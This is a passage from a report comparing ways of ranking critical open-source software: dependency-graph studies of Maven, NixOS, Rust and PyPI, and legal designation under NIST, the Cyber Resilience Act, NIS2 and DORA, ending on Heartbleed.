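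The study shows that the two methods differ, but it can't show which is right because Pfeiffer defined critical projects as central ones with few developers. The truck factor can also mislead. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, had a truck factor of one because its original author wrote most of the lines, although a group now maintains it. Several of the top packages are testing tools, such as JUnit for Java and PHPUnit for PHP. Programmers run these on their own machines and build servers, so an ordinary bug in one would rarely affect a hospital or a bank, but an attacker who took one over could still steal developers' passwords.

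In *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network*, Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman (2025) studied dependencies on a much larger scale. They started from the 5,000 Java packages with the most incoming arrows and followed the links two steps outwards, reaching about 1.4 million points and 20.9 million arrows. A small number of packages had a great many connections, while most had few. The researchers conclude that trouble in one of these hubs could spread through much of the collection.

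Their rankings also depend heavily on the measure. The top ten packages by PageRank and the top ten by betweenness have no entry in common. One package from the Apache Felix project takes up six of the ten PageRank places, once as a library and five times as individual releases, probably because the graph treats libraries and their releases as the same kind of node. The betweenness list has more recognisable infrastructure, including the logging library log4j-core and spring-core, which many Java business systems are built on.

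The sample limits what the study can show about ordinary packages. Even the "leaf" packages, which the researchers list as having the fewest incoming dependencies, each had more than 2,700 of them. The finding that 99.8% of points belong to one connected group is also less striking because the sample consists of the neighbourhoods of the best-connected packages.

*Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs* (Tatschner, Heinl et al., 2025) studies NixOS, a version of Linux whose package collection is smaller but has fewer gaps. NixOS describes all its packages in one programming language, including system libraries that PyPI and npm leave out. The paper extracts a graph of 82,011 packages and 273,681 dependencies and ranks the packages by Katz centrality. This measure resembles PageRank, but each package passes a fixed fraction of its score to every dependency instead of splitting it, so L would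 not become less important if a package that uses it added a second library.

The ranking depends heavily on the fraction chosen. NetworkX, the software the researchers used, sets it to 0.1 by default. At that value, the invented graph gives F 1.40, U 1.30 and L 1.14, the same order as a count of direct dependents. L overtakes U only when the fraction is above 0.5, and overtakes F only when it is above 0.75.

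The team examined the top 200 packages by hand, discarded 35 that were duplicates or otherwise unsuitable, and studied the remaining 165. The largest group of projects had a single maintainer with no identifiable employer, and only 15.7% had a company behind them. Sixteen had known vulnerabilities still open in Debian, another Linux distribution, whose records the team had to match to NixOS packages by hand. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, had six such vulnerabilities each. But some projects were well staffed, and in the median project six developers accounted for 80% of the commits.

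Some of the ranking reflects how programmers divide up their code. Haskell, a language with a modest following, came second to C among the 165 projects. Its programmers split basic functions such as lists into many small packages, each with its own dependents, whereas Python includes them in its standard library. Anyone who used such a graph to distribute AI credits would have to correct for this, or Haskell would receive far more than its share.

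### What happens when developers leave

The truck factor covers one project at a time, and few studies have followed the consequences of a developer's departure through the graph. Schueller and Wachs (2022), in *Modeling Interconnected Social and Technical Risks in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, did so for packages written in Rust. Their model gives each library $i$ a chance of continuing to work:

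$$S_i = \sqrt{c_i \, d_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the share of the library's recent commits whose authors are still active, and $d_i$ is the average chance that its direct dependencies still work. A library that has lost half its contributors and a third of its dependencies scores about 0.58, which means it has a 42% chance of failing.

In the invented graph, suppose two developers each made half of L's commits and one leaves. L's score falls to 0.71. F keeps all its own developers but depends on L, so its score is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84. The four apps score 0.92, so the damage shrinks with each step but doesn't disappear. If L had only one developer and that person left, L, F and all four apps would score zero. That is far too severe because a finished library can keep working for years after its author loses interest.

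Schueller and Wachs modelled the removal of each Rust developer in turn, using commits from 2021, and weighted each library's risk by its share of downloads. The ten most important developers accounted for 43% of the total modelled risk. To rank libraries, they repeated the calculation with one library at a time protected from failure and measured how far the total risk fell. Some libraries in the top ten by this measure, including rand, which generates random numbers, were not in the top 100 by number of transitive dependents.

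They then tested where to send extra developers. In the model, each one joins a single library and makes about one commit every weekday. The table shows how much total risk falls when the developers go to the highest-ranked libraries on different lists.

| List used to place developers | 10 added | 100 added | 1,000 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own ranking | 14.8% | 45.3% | 84.9% |
| Downloads | 6.5% | 43.7% | 83.4% |
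| Transitive dependents | 11.2% | 28.0% | 66.3% |
| GitHub stars | 0.1% | 2.0% | 26.2% |

Star counts are a poor guide. The other results should be read with caution, because the same model produces one of the rankings and is used to evaluate it. The evaluation also favors downloads, since the model weights failures by downloads. Even so, ranking by the number of transitive dependents beats ranking by downloads when there are only ten developers to assign, and it requires only the dependency graph.

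The model has had one informal test. In the summer of 2020, Mozilla, which employed many of Rust's core developers, laid off many of them at once. The researchers report that Rust seems to have weathered the layoffs. Perhaps many of these developers kept contributing from other jobs, whereas the model removes them completely.

### The PyPI study of 2026

The largest of these attempts to connect graphs with decisions about help is Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*. In February 2026 they collected 718,750 Python packages and just over two million dependencies from PyPI. For each package they also took a maintenance score from 0 to 10, which OpenSSF's Scorecard calculates from commits and issue activity over the previous 90 days. They define the impact of a package $p$ as

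$$E(p) = \Delta m_p \times R(p)$$

where $\Delta m_p$ is a simulated change in its maintenance score and $R(p)$ is the number of packages that need $p$, directly or transitively, counting $p$ itself. There are two scenarios. In the improvement scenario, a package's maintenance score rises to 10, and in the regression scenario it falls to 0.

Suppose L in the invented graph has a maintenance score of 9 and U has a score of 2. L reaches six packages and U reaches four, counting themselves. The gain from improvement is (10 − 9) × 6 = 6 for L and (10 − 2) × 4 = 32 for U. The loss from regression is 9 × 6 = 54 for L and 2 × 4 = 8 for U. The improvement scenario therefore favours neglected packages, and the regression scenario favours active ones that many others need.

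The researchers ranked all packages under both scenarios, took enough from the top of each list to reach 80% of the total impact, and combined the two sets. This gave 730 packages, about 0.1% of PyPI. They compared this set with the packages that three existing funding schemes support, and with the top 730 packages by PageRank. Tidelift pays maintainers from company subscriptions, based on which packages its customers use. Ecosyste.ms runs funds for widely reused projects. GitHub Sponsors lets anyone donate to a developer, and the researchers counted a package as supported if its owner had received at least one donation.

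| Set of packages | Number | Share of improvement impact | Share of regression impact | Packages with one maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by modelled impact | 730 | 80% | 82% | 43% |
| Top 730 by PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% | not given |
| Tidelift, full support | 277 | 23% | 39% | 37% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 26% | 38% | 24% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 28% | 37% | 26% |

The impact figures come from a model, not from observed harm. The 0.1% of packages account for 80% of a total that the researchers obtained by multiplying simulated changes in an activity score by numbers of dependents, not for 80% of outages or breaches. Raising a score to 10 means more commits and more discussion of issues in the last 90 days, which a finished library may not need. Tsakpinis and colleagues acknowledge that the score captures only part of a project's health and that they have not tested the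 model against the results of real support.

The comparison with the funding schemes is also partly circular, because the model that chose the 730 packages also scored them. Comparisons between the schemes are fairer. Ecosyste.ms reaches about the same share of impact as Tidelift with roughly a third as many packages. GitHub Sponsors needs more than 20,000 packages to reach that share, probably because donors choose developers they know and like. But the schemes differ in purpose, and Tidelift's customers might reasonably expect their money to go to the packages they use.

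The overlap with PageRank is greater than the researchers suggest. They report a similarity of 41% between the two lists of 730 packages, which they calculate by dividing the 425 shared packages by all the packages on either list. The shared packages make up 58% of each list. PageRank also did slightly better in the regression scenario, which comes closer to measuring how much would go wrong if a package decayed. Its poor results on improvement are unsurprising, since it doesn't take into account which packages are neglected.

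The rank correlation between downloads and PageRank across PyPI was only 0.31. Finished tools that people install directly can have many downloads and no dependents, while packages that few people download may depend on a small library deep in the graph. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) found that most measures of popularity on npm were not strongly correlated either. Hardly anybody uses most PyPI packages, so the correlation among the top few hundred could be higher or lower. Even so, an AI company offering help to the most downloaded packages should not assume that it has covered the most central ones.

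The study's maintainer count is rough because it assumes one maintainer for any project under a personal account, however many people contribute, and counts every listed member of an organisation. Still, 43% of the most influential packages are on personal accounts, which is a good reason to check who does the work. Nearly all of the 730 publish contact details, so it would usually be possible to ask.

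### Code from outside the graph

Most of these graphs cover only dependencies within one collection. Every Python package needs the Python interpreter, which needs C libraries such as OpenSSL, but PyPI's graph has no links to the interpreter or these libraries. Pfeiffer's method therefore cannot identify OpenSSL as critical, even though the study opens with OpenSSL as its example of a critical project.

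Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured part of this gap in *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications*. Some Python packages include copies of libraries written in other languages. Only 1,878 of the top 100,000 packages on PyPI, about 2%, do this, but 28% of PyPI relies on one of them, directly or through other packages. The package igraph, for example, includes its own copy of libxml2, a library for reading XML. Operating system updates don't change that copy, so it remains vulnerable until igraph's maintainers publish a new version.

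To find out where such copies came from, the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the code with those of libraries in Linux distributions. When nothing matched, they ran a small test to get the library's version. This worked for about 95% of the copies with at least one known vulnerability, so somebody could add many of the missing arrows. So far the researchers have done this for one collection.

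Developers also copy individual files from one project into another without declaring a dependency. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026), in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*, sampled 0.1% of the commits in a huge archive of open-source code and found 690,500 cases of copying. Developers recorded where the files came from in only 4.3% of cases, and the version in 2.0%. The copied files had a median age of 155 days. Earlier research they cite found that dependency analysis could detect only 2.43% of this kind of reuse.

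Point Cloud Library, which processes three-dimensional scans, contained code copied from the compression library zlib. A vulnerability in that code went unfixed there for nearly nine years after its discovery because no scanner could connect the copy with the original. A dependency graph would not count Point Cloud Library as a user of zlib.

He and colleagues counted only files identical to an earlier one, so they missed every copy that somebody had edited. They also counted many templates, images and automatically generated files, which would add little to any ranking of critical code. The most worrying group is copied libraries, which accounted for 88% of the 17,314 copying commits they found that carried a known vulnerability.

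### Arrows that lead to unused code

An arrow in a dependency graph means that one package declares a need for another, but it doesn't show how much of the other package the first one uses. A program may call one function from a large library, and a flaw in a different function may never affect the program.

The number of packages that depend on vulnerable code is therefore an upper limit on the number that run it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) traced a single vulnerability to 24,882 packages, some of which probably never run the faulty code. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied ten vulnerabilities in libraries that Python packages include. They found 39 packages with vulnerable copies and 312 whose own code could reach the faulty functions through their dependencies. Since the researchers reported the problems, maintainers have fixed 54.

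This check is hard to repeat for whole collections of packages. *Hidden Amplifiers*, which scores individual functions, traces calls only within each dependency. Tracing calls between packages remains difficult because programs can choose what to load while they run. The study's method also processes about three packages a minute, so covering PyPI would take more than five months, and many packages would have changed by then.

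A graph of declared dependencies gives a much better estimate of the damage from a hijacked package than from an ordinary bug. A bug does harm only if a program runs the faulty code, but an attacker who takes over a package can add code that runs as soon as somebody installs it, even if the program never uses the package.

### Closed products and incomplete graphs

Companies do not publish the dependencies of their own programs. If the four apps in the invented graph were the payment systems of four large banks, a public graph would omit them, leaving F with no dependents and L with one. If U's three apps were public games, U would rank first. Even if the banks' systems appeared in the graph, PageRank would give them the same basic score as the games.

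A sample of private programs would help, but less with ranking dependencies than with finding them. In *Tracing dependency networks explains how origins shape downstream vulnerability*, Niu, Azhar and colleagues (2026) generated 1,620 artificial networks and traced backwards from some of the finished products to find what they relied on. Tracing about 7% of the products was enough on average to find 90% of the starting points, which correspond to packages that depend on nothing else. Getting a stable ranking of the links required about 88%, because the ranking counts how many pairs of a starting point and a finished product each link connects, and a small sample leaves out most of the products.

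Real dependency graphs may be easier or harder than artificial ones, and Niu and colleagues ranked links instead of packages. But the difference is so large that it probably holds in some form. Scans of company code, such as those behind the Census, may find most of the important foundational packages but rank them much less reliably. An AI company that can help a few hundred projects might not need exact ranks.

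The same study shows why alternatives matter. Under one of its rules, a product fails if it loses any input, as most software does. Under others, it survives if enough inputs remain, and the losses are smaller. Package graphs seldom record whether a program could switch to another library within an hour, although that option would make the first library less critical.

### Fake dependents

Anyone can add arrows to a dependency graph by publishing a package. In the invented graph, two fake packages that depend only on U would raise its PageRank to 5.25 and put it first. Three would put it first by count of all dependents.

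In 2016 somebody wrote a program that filled npm with spam packages, each with a huge number of dependencies, which inflated the dependent counts of the packages they listed. This kind of spam distorts PageRank less than it distorts a simple count of dependents. A fake package with 1,000 dependencies passes each of them less than a thousandth of its PageRank score, but adds one to each of their dependent counts.

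The tea scheme made cheating profitable by basing payments on a PageRank-like score. Swierzy and colleagues found that most of the highest-scoring projects in the scheme's trial version had disappeared from npm or been replaced with a security notice. Those with surviving records had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week. Later, AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* reported ten times as many packages as Sonatype had found in April 2024. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*, earlier reports had traced about 80,000 of them to 18 accounts. Having so few accounts involved makes this campaign fairly easy to clean up, but a more careful cheat would use more accounts and fewer packages.

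A version called personalised PageRank offers a better defence. It gives a basic score only to a chosen set of packages, such as programs that hospitals or power companies are known to run, rather than to every package. Fake packages outside the set start with no score, so they have none to pass on. Pfeiffer suggests the same method for finding projects that matter only in one field, which a ranking of a whole collection can underrate. It would also let a regulator give the four banks' payment systems more weight than the three games. But somebody has to choose the starting set, and that choice would largely determine which packages ranked highest.

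## Designation by law and regulation

Governments, unlike foundations and AI companies, can make a bank reveal which programs its payment system needs. Since 2021, authorities in the United States and the European Union have created several legal categories for critical software, or for the organisations that run or supply it. Designation is the formal decision to place a product or an organisation in such a category. Some rules depend on what the software does, and others on how large an organisation is or who its customers are.

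### Software with special access: the American definition

In May 2021, after attackers had reached US federal agencies through a tampered update from the software company SolarWinds, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity. It gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, 45 days to define critical software. According to NIST's *Critical Software Definition* (2021), the order required the definition to reflect how much privilege or access the software needs, its ties to other software, its direct access to networks and computing resources, whether it performs a function critical to trust, and how much harm a compromise could cause.

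NIST decided that software is critical if it has at least one of five attributes, or directly depends on a component that has one:

- It runs with elevated privileges, meaning rights to change a system that ordinary programs lack, or it manages privileges.
- It has direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources.
- It controls access to data or to operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.
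- It performs a function critical to trust, such as protecting a network.
- It operates outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

No test in this list directly measures potential for harm. NIST used access as a substitute, which is practical because an engineer can tell from a program's design whether it needs administrator rights, without knowing who uses it. But the definition therefore ignores the number of users. A remote-access tool with forty customers meets it, as Windows does, while a program that calculates drug doses for half a country's hospitals may not meet it if it runs without special rights.

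NIST also drew up a preliminary list of eleven product categories:

- identity and access management
- operating systems, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine) and container environments
- web browsers
- endpoint security, such as antivirus programs
- network control
- network protection
- network monitoring and configuration
- operational monitoring and analysis
- remote scanning
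- remote access and configuration management
- backup, recovery and remote storage

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised agencies to start with standalone, on-premises software and leave cloud services, software development tools and the software inside devices for later. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was to decide the final categories.

The order also required NIST to publish security measures for critical software by July 2021, according to NIST's *Securing Critical Software* (2021). Agencies that run the software must carry out these measures, which include stronger logins and prompt patching. In August the White House budget office gave agencies 60 days to identify their own critical software.

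In October 2021, after talks with the National Security Council and the budget office, NIST added a note that kept the definition's wording but limited its use to the government's own management of software. The order's purchasing requirements would cover all software, critical or not. A company whose product meets the definition therefore gets no special duties or help from it. The definition is a guide to which programs a federal agency should secure first, not the US government's view of which software matters most to the country.

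### Product classes in the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, also classifies software by function, but it puts duties on the companies that sell the software. It covers almost every product that contains software, from phone apps to routers. Most products fall into a default group, and the Act sets stricter checks for those classed as important or critical.

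| Group | Examples | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Games, photo editors | The maker assesses its own product |
| Important, class I (19 categories) | Operating systems, browsers, password managers, routers, internet-connected toys | The maker may assess its own product if it follows recognised standards, and otherwise needs an outside assessor |
| Important, class II (4 categories) | Hypervisors, firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | An outside assessor or a security certificate |
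| Critical (3 categories) | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways, hardware that guards encryption keys | As for class II, unless the European Commission makes a certificate compulsory |

The legal tests for the classes come fairly close to measuring criticality. A product category can count as important if it mainly protects other products, or if it performs a central function whose failure could damage many other products or people's health. To call a category critical, the Commission must also consider how much essential organisations depend on it and whether a flaw could disrupt supply chains across the EU.

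The resulting classes are still a poor ranking of products by harm. All three critical categories are hardware, and operating systems, which run nearly all other software, share a class with talking toys and baby monitors. The classes reflect how strict a check each kind of product needs before sale, and a toy that records children needs a strict one even though its failure would not spread to other systems.

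A product's class depends on its core function. A news app that contains a small browser stays in the default group because its core function is to show news. In November 2025 the Commission adopted technical descriptions of all 26 categories so that makers could classify their products. No authority designates individual products, and the number of copies sold doesn't affect a product's class.

The Act treats open-source software more leniently. It covers products supplied commercially, so it does not apply to a volunteer who publishes a library without making money from it. It also recognises open-source stewards, which are organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source products meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some exploited flaws and serious incidents, but regulators cannot fine them.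 A company that sells an important product as open source may do its own assessment of the product if it publishes the technical documentation.

Most of these rules are not yet in force as of December 2026. Since 11 September, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. For a vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. These duties are the same for a game and a firewall, and the checks before sale and the article on stewards don't take effect until December 2027, so a product's class makes no practical difference to its maker's duties until then.

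### Organisations by sector and size: NIS2

The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, water, digital infrastructure and food. It generally applies to those with at least 50 staff, or with annual turnover and a balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Large organisations in the eleven most sensitive sectors count as essential, and most of the others count as important. Regulators can inspect essential organisations at any time but usually need evidence of a problem before they examine important ones. Essential organisations can face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

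Anyone with a company's staff list and accounts can apply these rules, and lobbying can't change how many people a company employs. But size is only a rough guide to harm. The general rule covers a biscuit factory with 60 staff but not a water company with 45, even though the water company may supply a whole town and the factory is easier to do without. The directive partly corrects for this by covering providers of domain-name services at any size and by letting governments add a small organisation that is the only provider of an essential service or whose failure could cause systemic risk.

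Each country keeps its own list and reviews it at least every two years. Governments tell the Commission how many organisations they have listed in each sector, but they don't have to publish the names. Banking is also one of NIS2's sectors, but a separate law called DORA replaces the directive's security rules for banks, according to the text of DORA that the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces.

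### Systemically important entities in the United States

American officials have tried for more than a decade to identify organisations whose failure would spread to others. A 2013 executive order required the Department of Homeland Security to list infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. The department notified the owners in confidence, and they could ask it to reconsider. The order barred officials from listing commercial information technology products, so the list could include a power company but not the software that many power companies used.

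In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a body Congress set up to devise a cybersecurity strategy, proposed a law that would give the most systemically important organisations special government help and impose extra security duties on them. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. Industry groups objected, and Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

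President Biden then acted without a new law. In an April 2024 national security memorandum, he directed CISA to identify systemically important entities, defined as organisations whose infrastructure could cause nationally significant and cascading harm if disrupted. Officials were to use the non-public list to decide who should get federal information and support first. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of the policy, which left the list's future in doubt.

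Of the legal definitions in use, this one comes closest to capturing systemic risk, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. The government has a good reason to keep the list secret, since publishing it would help attackers choose targets. But secrecy also means that a company officials overlooked has no way to find out.

### How DORA finds critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Because much of these firms' risk comes from outside suppliers, the act also lets the EU's three financial supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical and oversee them directly. These supervisors, the European Supervisory Authorities, cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures, according to the first annual report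 under DORA (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

Their main evidence is a set of registers with information that no package collection could provide. Every financial firm must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and report it to its national regulator, which passes the data on. The register records which of the firm's functions each supplier supports and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

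*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (European Commission, 2024) sets out eleven indicators. Six are numerical, and a supplier must satisfy all six to be considered further. These six count only services that support a financial firm's critical or important functions.

| Indicator | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Reach | Serves at least 10% of the firms in some category, such as banks or clearing houses, and those clients hold at least 10% of the category's assets |
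| Importance of client banks | Serves one bank of global systemic importance, three others of systemic importance, or one of those others with a systemic score above 3,000 |
| Importance of other clients | Serves one systemic exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three other systemic firms that are not banks |
| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in some category have no alternative supplier, or would find it very hard to switch |

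Suppose the EU had 5,000 banks and 20 clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers of securities. A supplier with 400 client banks would reach 8% of the banks and fail the first test if it had few other clients. A supplier to two clearing houses would reach 10% of that category and pass if the two held a tenth of the category's assets. Without the categories, a count of customers, like a count of downloads, would rank the second supplier far below the first, although a failure at a clearing house could stop trading for thousands of firms.

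The substitutability test is stricter than it looks because its percentage is calculated over every firm in the category, including those that aren't customers. A supplier that serves 12% of banks and few other firms meets the test only if 10% of all banks, or five in six of its client banks, find it irreplaceable or very hard to leave.

The other five indicators require judgment. Officials consider how badly clients' work would suffer if the service stopped, whether suppliers rely on the same subcontractors, how much the important clients depend on one another, how critical the service is to their activities, and whether real alternatives exist.

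DORA uses private contracts to combine a supplier's reach, the importance of its users and the difficulty of switching. None of the rankings built from project activity or package graphs combines all three. But under DORA, a supplier with 9% of every category fails the first test, even if that amounts to many thousands of clients. Clients also judge how hard a supplier would be to replace, and a bank that has never tried to switch may not know. The data can be nearly a year old, because officials may use what they had at the end of the previous year.

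### The first DORA list

The authorities published the first list on 18 November 2025. ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), from the securities supervisor, names 19 companies:

| Type of supplier | Companies |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Telecoms | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, IBM, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
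| Financial data | Bloomberg, LSEG |
| Business software | FIS, SAP |

The grouping is not official. The authorities published the names in alphabetical order without scores or reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether, for example, Amazon Web Services qualified easily and Colt only narrowly. Almost all the companies supply services or infrastructure, so the list is of little use for identifying which programs are critical.

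A-Team Insight's *DORA CTPP List Published, But Who's Missing?* points to some prominent absences, including CrowdStrike, the security company whose faulty update crashed Windows computers at banks and exchanges in July 2024, and Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites and had a worldwide outage the day the list came out. The authorities haven't explained either absence. One possible reason is the substitutability test. A firm might be able to replace Cloudflare within a few months, which would count against designation but wouldn't help a broker whose website is down during an outage.

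A-Team Insight also mentions SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, which is off the list because the law exempts it. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* (2025) explains that SWIFT is exempt because it is already subject to oversight linked to central banks. The list is therefore not a complete ranking, as it omits some of Europe's most critical financial systems that other bodies already oversee. The act also exempts financial firms that provide technology to one another, suppliers that serve only their own corporate group, and suppliers that work in a single member state for firms active only there.

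AI developers are also absent so far. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI companies were likely to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable. Banks often buy an AI model through a cloud company, so the developer may not appear as their direct supplier. The rules count indirect reliance through subcontractors, but officials first have to trace it.

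### The supplier's right to be heard

Advisera's *Article 31*, a consultancy's copy of DORA's article on designation, sets out the procedure. The authorities first notify a supplier of the result of their assessment. The supplier then has six weeks to send a reasoned statement with any information it considers relevant. The authorities must consider the statement, and may ask for more information within 30 days, before making a final decision. Oversight begins no later than one month after they notify the supplier of that decision, and the supplier must tell its financial clients about the designation. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) confirms that the companies on the first list had this chance to respond. It doesn't report whether any supplier avoided designation by doing so. EU law also allows appeals to the three authorities'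 shared board, and then to the EU courts.

A supplier that isn't on the list also has the right to apply to join it. It pays a fixed fee and must receive a decision within six months.

Designated companies pay fees that cover the full cost of overseeing them. Officials can demand documents, carry out investigations, inspect premises, and impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate. Their recommendations on how to reduce risk are not binding, but national regulators take them into account when supervising the banks that use the company. A designated company from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months, or EU financial firms may no longer use it. Even so, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports concern that regulators' control over the big cloud companies could be limited.

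### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it sorts | Main data | What is public | Review | Ways to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US critical software definition | Software, by function and access | Agencies' own inventories | The definition and categories | No fixed cycle | None for developers, who have no duties under it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product categories, by core function | Lawmakers' and officials' judgment | Categories and technical descriptions | The Commission can amend the categories | Makers classify their own products and can contest a regulator's decision |
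| NIS2 | Organisations, by sector and size | Staff numbers and accounts | The rules, but usually not the names | At least every two years | National procedures and courts |
| US systemically important entities | Organisations, by cascading harm | Government assessments | The definition, but not the names | Regular updates planned | No public procedure |
| DORA | Technology suppliers, by reach, clients and substitutability | Registers of contracts | The method and names, but no scores | Every year | Six-week statement, then appeal |

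DORA does best on most of these points, partly because its task is easier. It covers one sector, whose regulators already collected a great deal of data and had lists of systemically important banks. To copy the method for hospitals or water companies, a regulator would first have to decide which of them were systemic and make them report their suppliers.

### A small library under each regime

Suppose the quiet library from the earlier example, which its only maintainer finished three years ago, decodes images. The maintainer is unpaid, and most European banks use products that contain a copy.

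Under the American definition, an operating system that includes the image-decoding library is critical because it has privileged access to the machine. The library itself is not, because decoding images involves none of the five attributes. Criticality passes from a component to the products that directly depend on it, the reverse of a dependency-graph ranking. If the library checked digital signatures instead, it would probably qualify, because that function is critical to trust. Every program that directly depended on it would then qualify too.

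The Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to the maintainer, who isn't selling anything. A foundation that took over the project would probably become a steward. From December 2027, companies that build the library into their products must report any flaw they find in it to the maintainer and share any fix they have written. This could help the maintainer, but it could also bring many more reports, because companies must report flaws even if they haven't fixed them.

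NIS2 does not cover the library because a single volunteer is not an organisation in a listed sector, and a three-person company would usually be too small. The American list of systemically important entities covers those who own, operate or control critical infrastructure, which the maintainer does not.

DORA comes least close to covering the library. According to Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, the act defines a supplier as an undertaking that provides ongoing technology services. A bank that downloads a free library signs no contract, so the library never enters the bank's register. Even if four thousand banks relied on it, its reach under DORA would be 0% in every category.

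Legal designation under DORA therefore covers systemic risk from market concentration, while a package graph covers shared components, and each largely misses what the other covers. The two kinds of evidence could be combined. DORA's overseers can already demand documents from the 19 companies, and could probably ask which open-source packages their services to banks rely on. The answers would give personalised PageRank a starting set chosen by published criteria.

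### Lists that impose duties and lists that grant benefits

Most of these regimes require the organisations they cover to pay for assessments, report incidents or open their offices to inspectors, or expose them to fines. American industry groups resisted such a regime in 2022, but some companies have been more receptive. When the DORA list came out, LSEG and Google Cloud said that they welcomed their designation, and Amazon Web Services said that it had been preparing for it, according to The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). At the Paris conference, Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight under DORA, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime.

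It is easy for companies to be polite in public about a new regulator, so their welcomes are weak evidence. But they may also see an advantage in designation. A bank choosing between suppliers might be reassured that officials inspect one of them, and the fees are small next to a large company's revenue. A smaller supplier near the 10% threshold would have more reason to argue that its clients could easily switch to another supplier.

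A list that grants early access to a strong AI model, free computing time or help with repairs reverses these incentives. In its application, a supplier would emphasise the facts it would play down in its six-week statement, such as how many banks depend on it and how badly they would cope without it. The likely error also changes, from wrongly leaving out organisations that argued against being listed to wrongly including organisations that argued for it. Two months of lobbying for Anthropic's Mythos Preview fit that pattern, and the selection of early users under the US executive order of June 2026 creates the same incentive.

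DORA's figures come from clients, so a supplier can't inflate them as easily as a maintainer can inflate a download count. At present a bank gains nothing by exaggerating how hard a supplier would be to replace. If designation brought the supplier free AI scans, the bank would be safer too, and its staff might choose "irreplaceable" more often. An existing list made to impose duties may therefore be a fairly reliable guide to criticality the first time it is used to hand out benefits, but become less reliable afterwards.

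Another approach is to attach duties to the benefits, as the Solarium Commission proposed. If companies had to accept inspections and publish how quickly they fixed flaws in return for early access, they would be less likely to exaggerate their importance. DORA's fee for voluntary applicants probably has a similar effect, since few companies would pay to be inspected without a serious case. But the same conditions would deter the library's maintainer, who has no time for an inspection and no money for a fee. For projects like that, someone else would have to take on the duties, such as the foundation that hosts the project or the companies that profit from it.

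The right to be heard also has to change. A list that grants benefits harms those it leaves out, but DORA gives only the suppliers that officials propose to include six weeks to submit a statement. DORA partly addresses this by letting any supplier apply to be considered and requiring that it get an answer. But the answer can take six months, while newly found flaws are usually kept secret for 90 days.

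## Past failures as a test of the methods

Five failures since 2014 are serious and well documented enough to test the methods. Heartbleed and Log4Shell were accidental flaws in shared open-source components, and the XZ Utils backdoor was a deliberate one. The other two failures were at CrowdStrike and Change Healthcare, dominant suppliers whose customers could not work as a result. A method passes if it would have ranked the software highly before the failure. Scores computed afterwards are poor evidence, because failures bring projects money, developers and attention.

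### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes of a server's memory per request. That memory could contain passwords or the server's secret key. According to Pfeiffer, two-thirds of web servers used OpenSSL at the time, but only versions released in the previous two years had the flaw. The web-measurement company Netcraft estimated that about 17.5% of encrypted sites were exposed.

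A few volunteers ran OpenSSL, with one full-time developer on a low income. *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015) adds that many bug reports went unanswered for long periods. These signs were public, but nobody was collecting them across projects, and companies that used OpenSSL could easily assume that somebody else was checking it.

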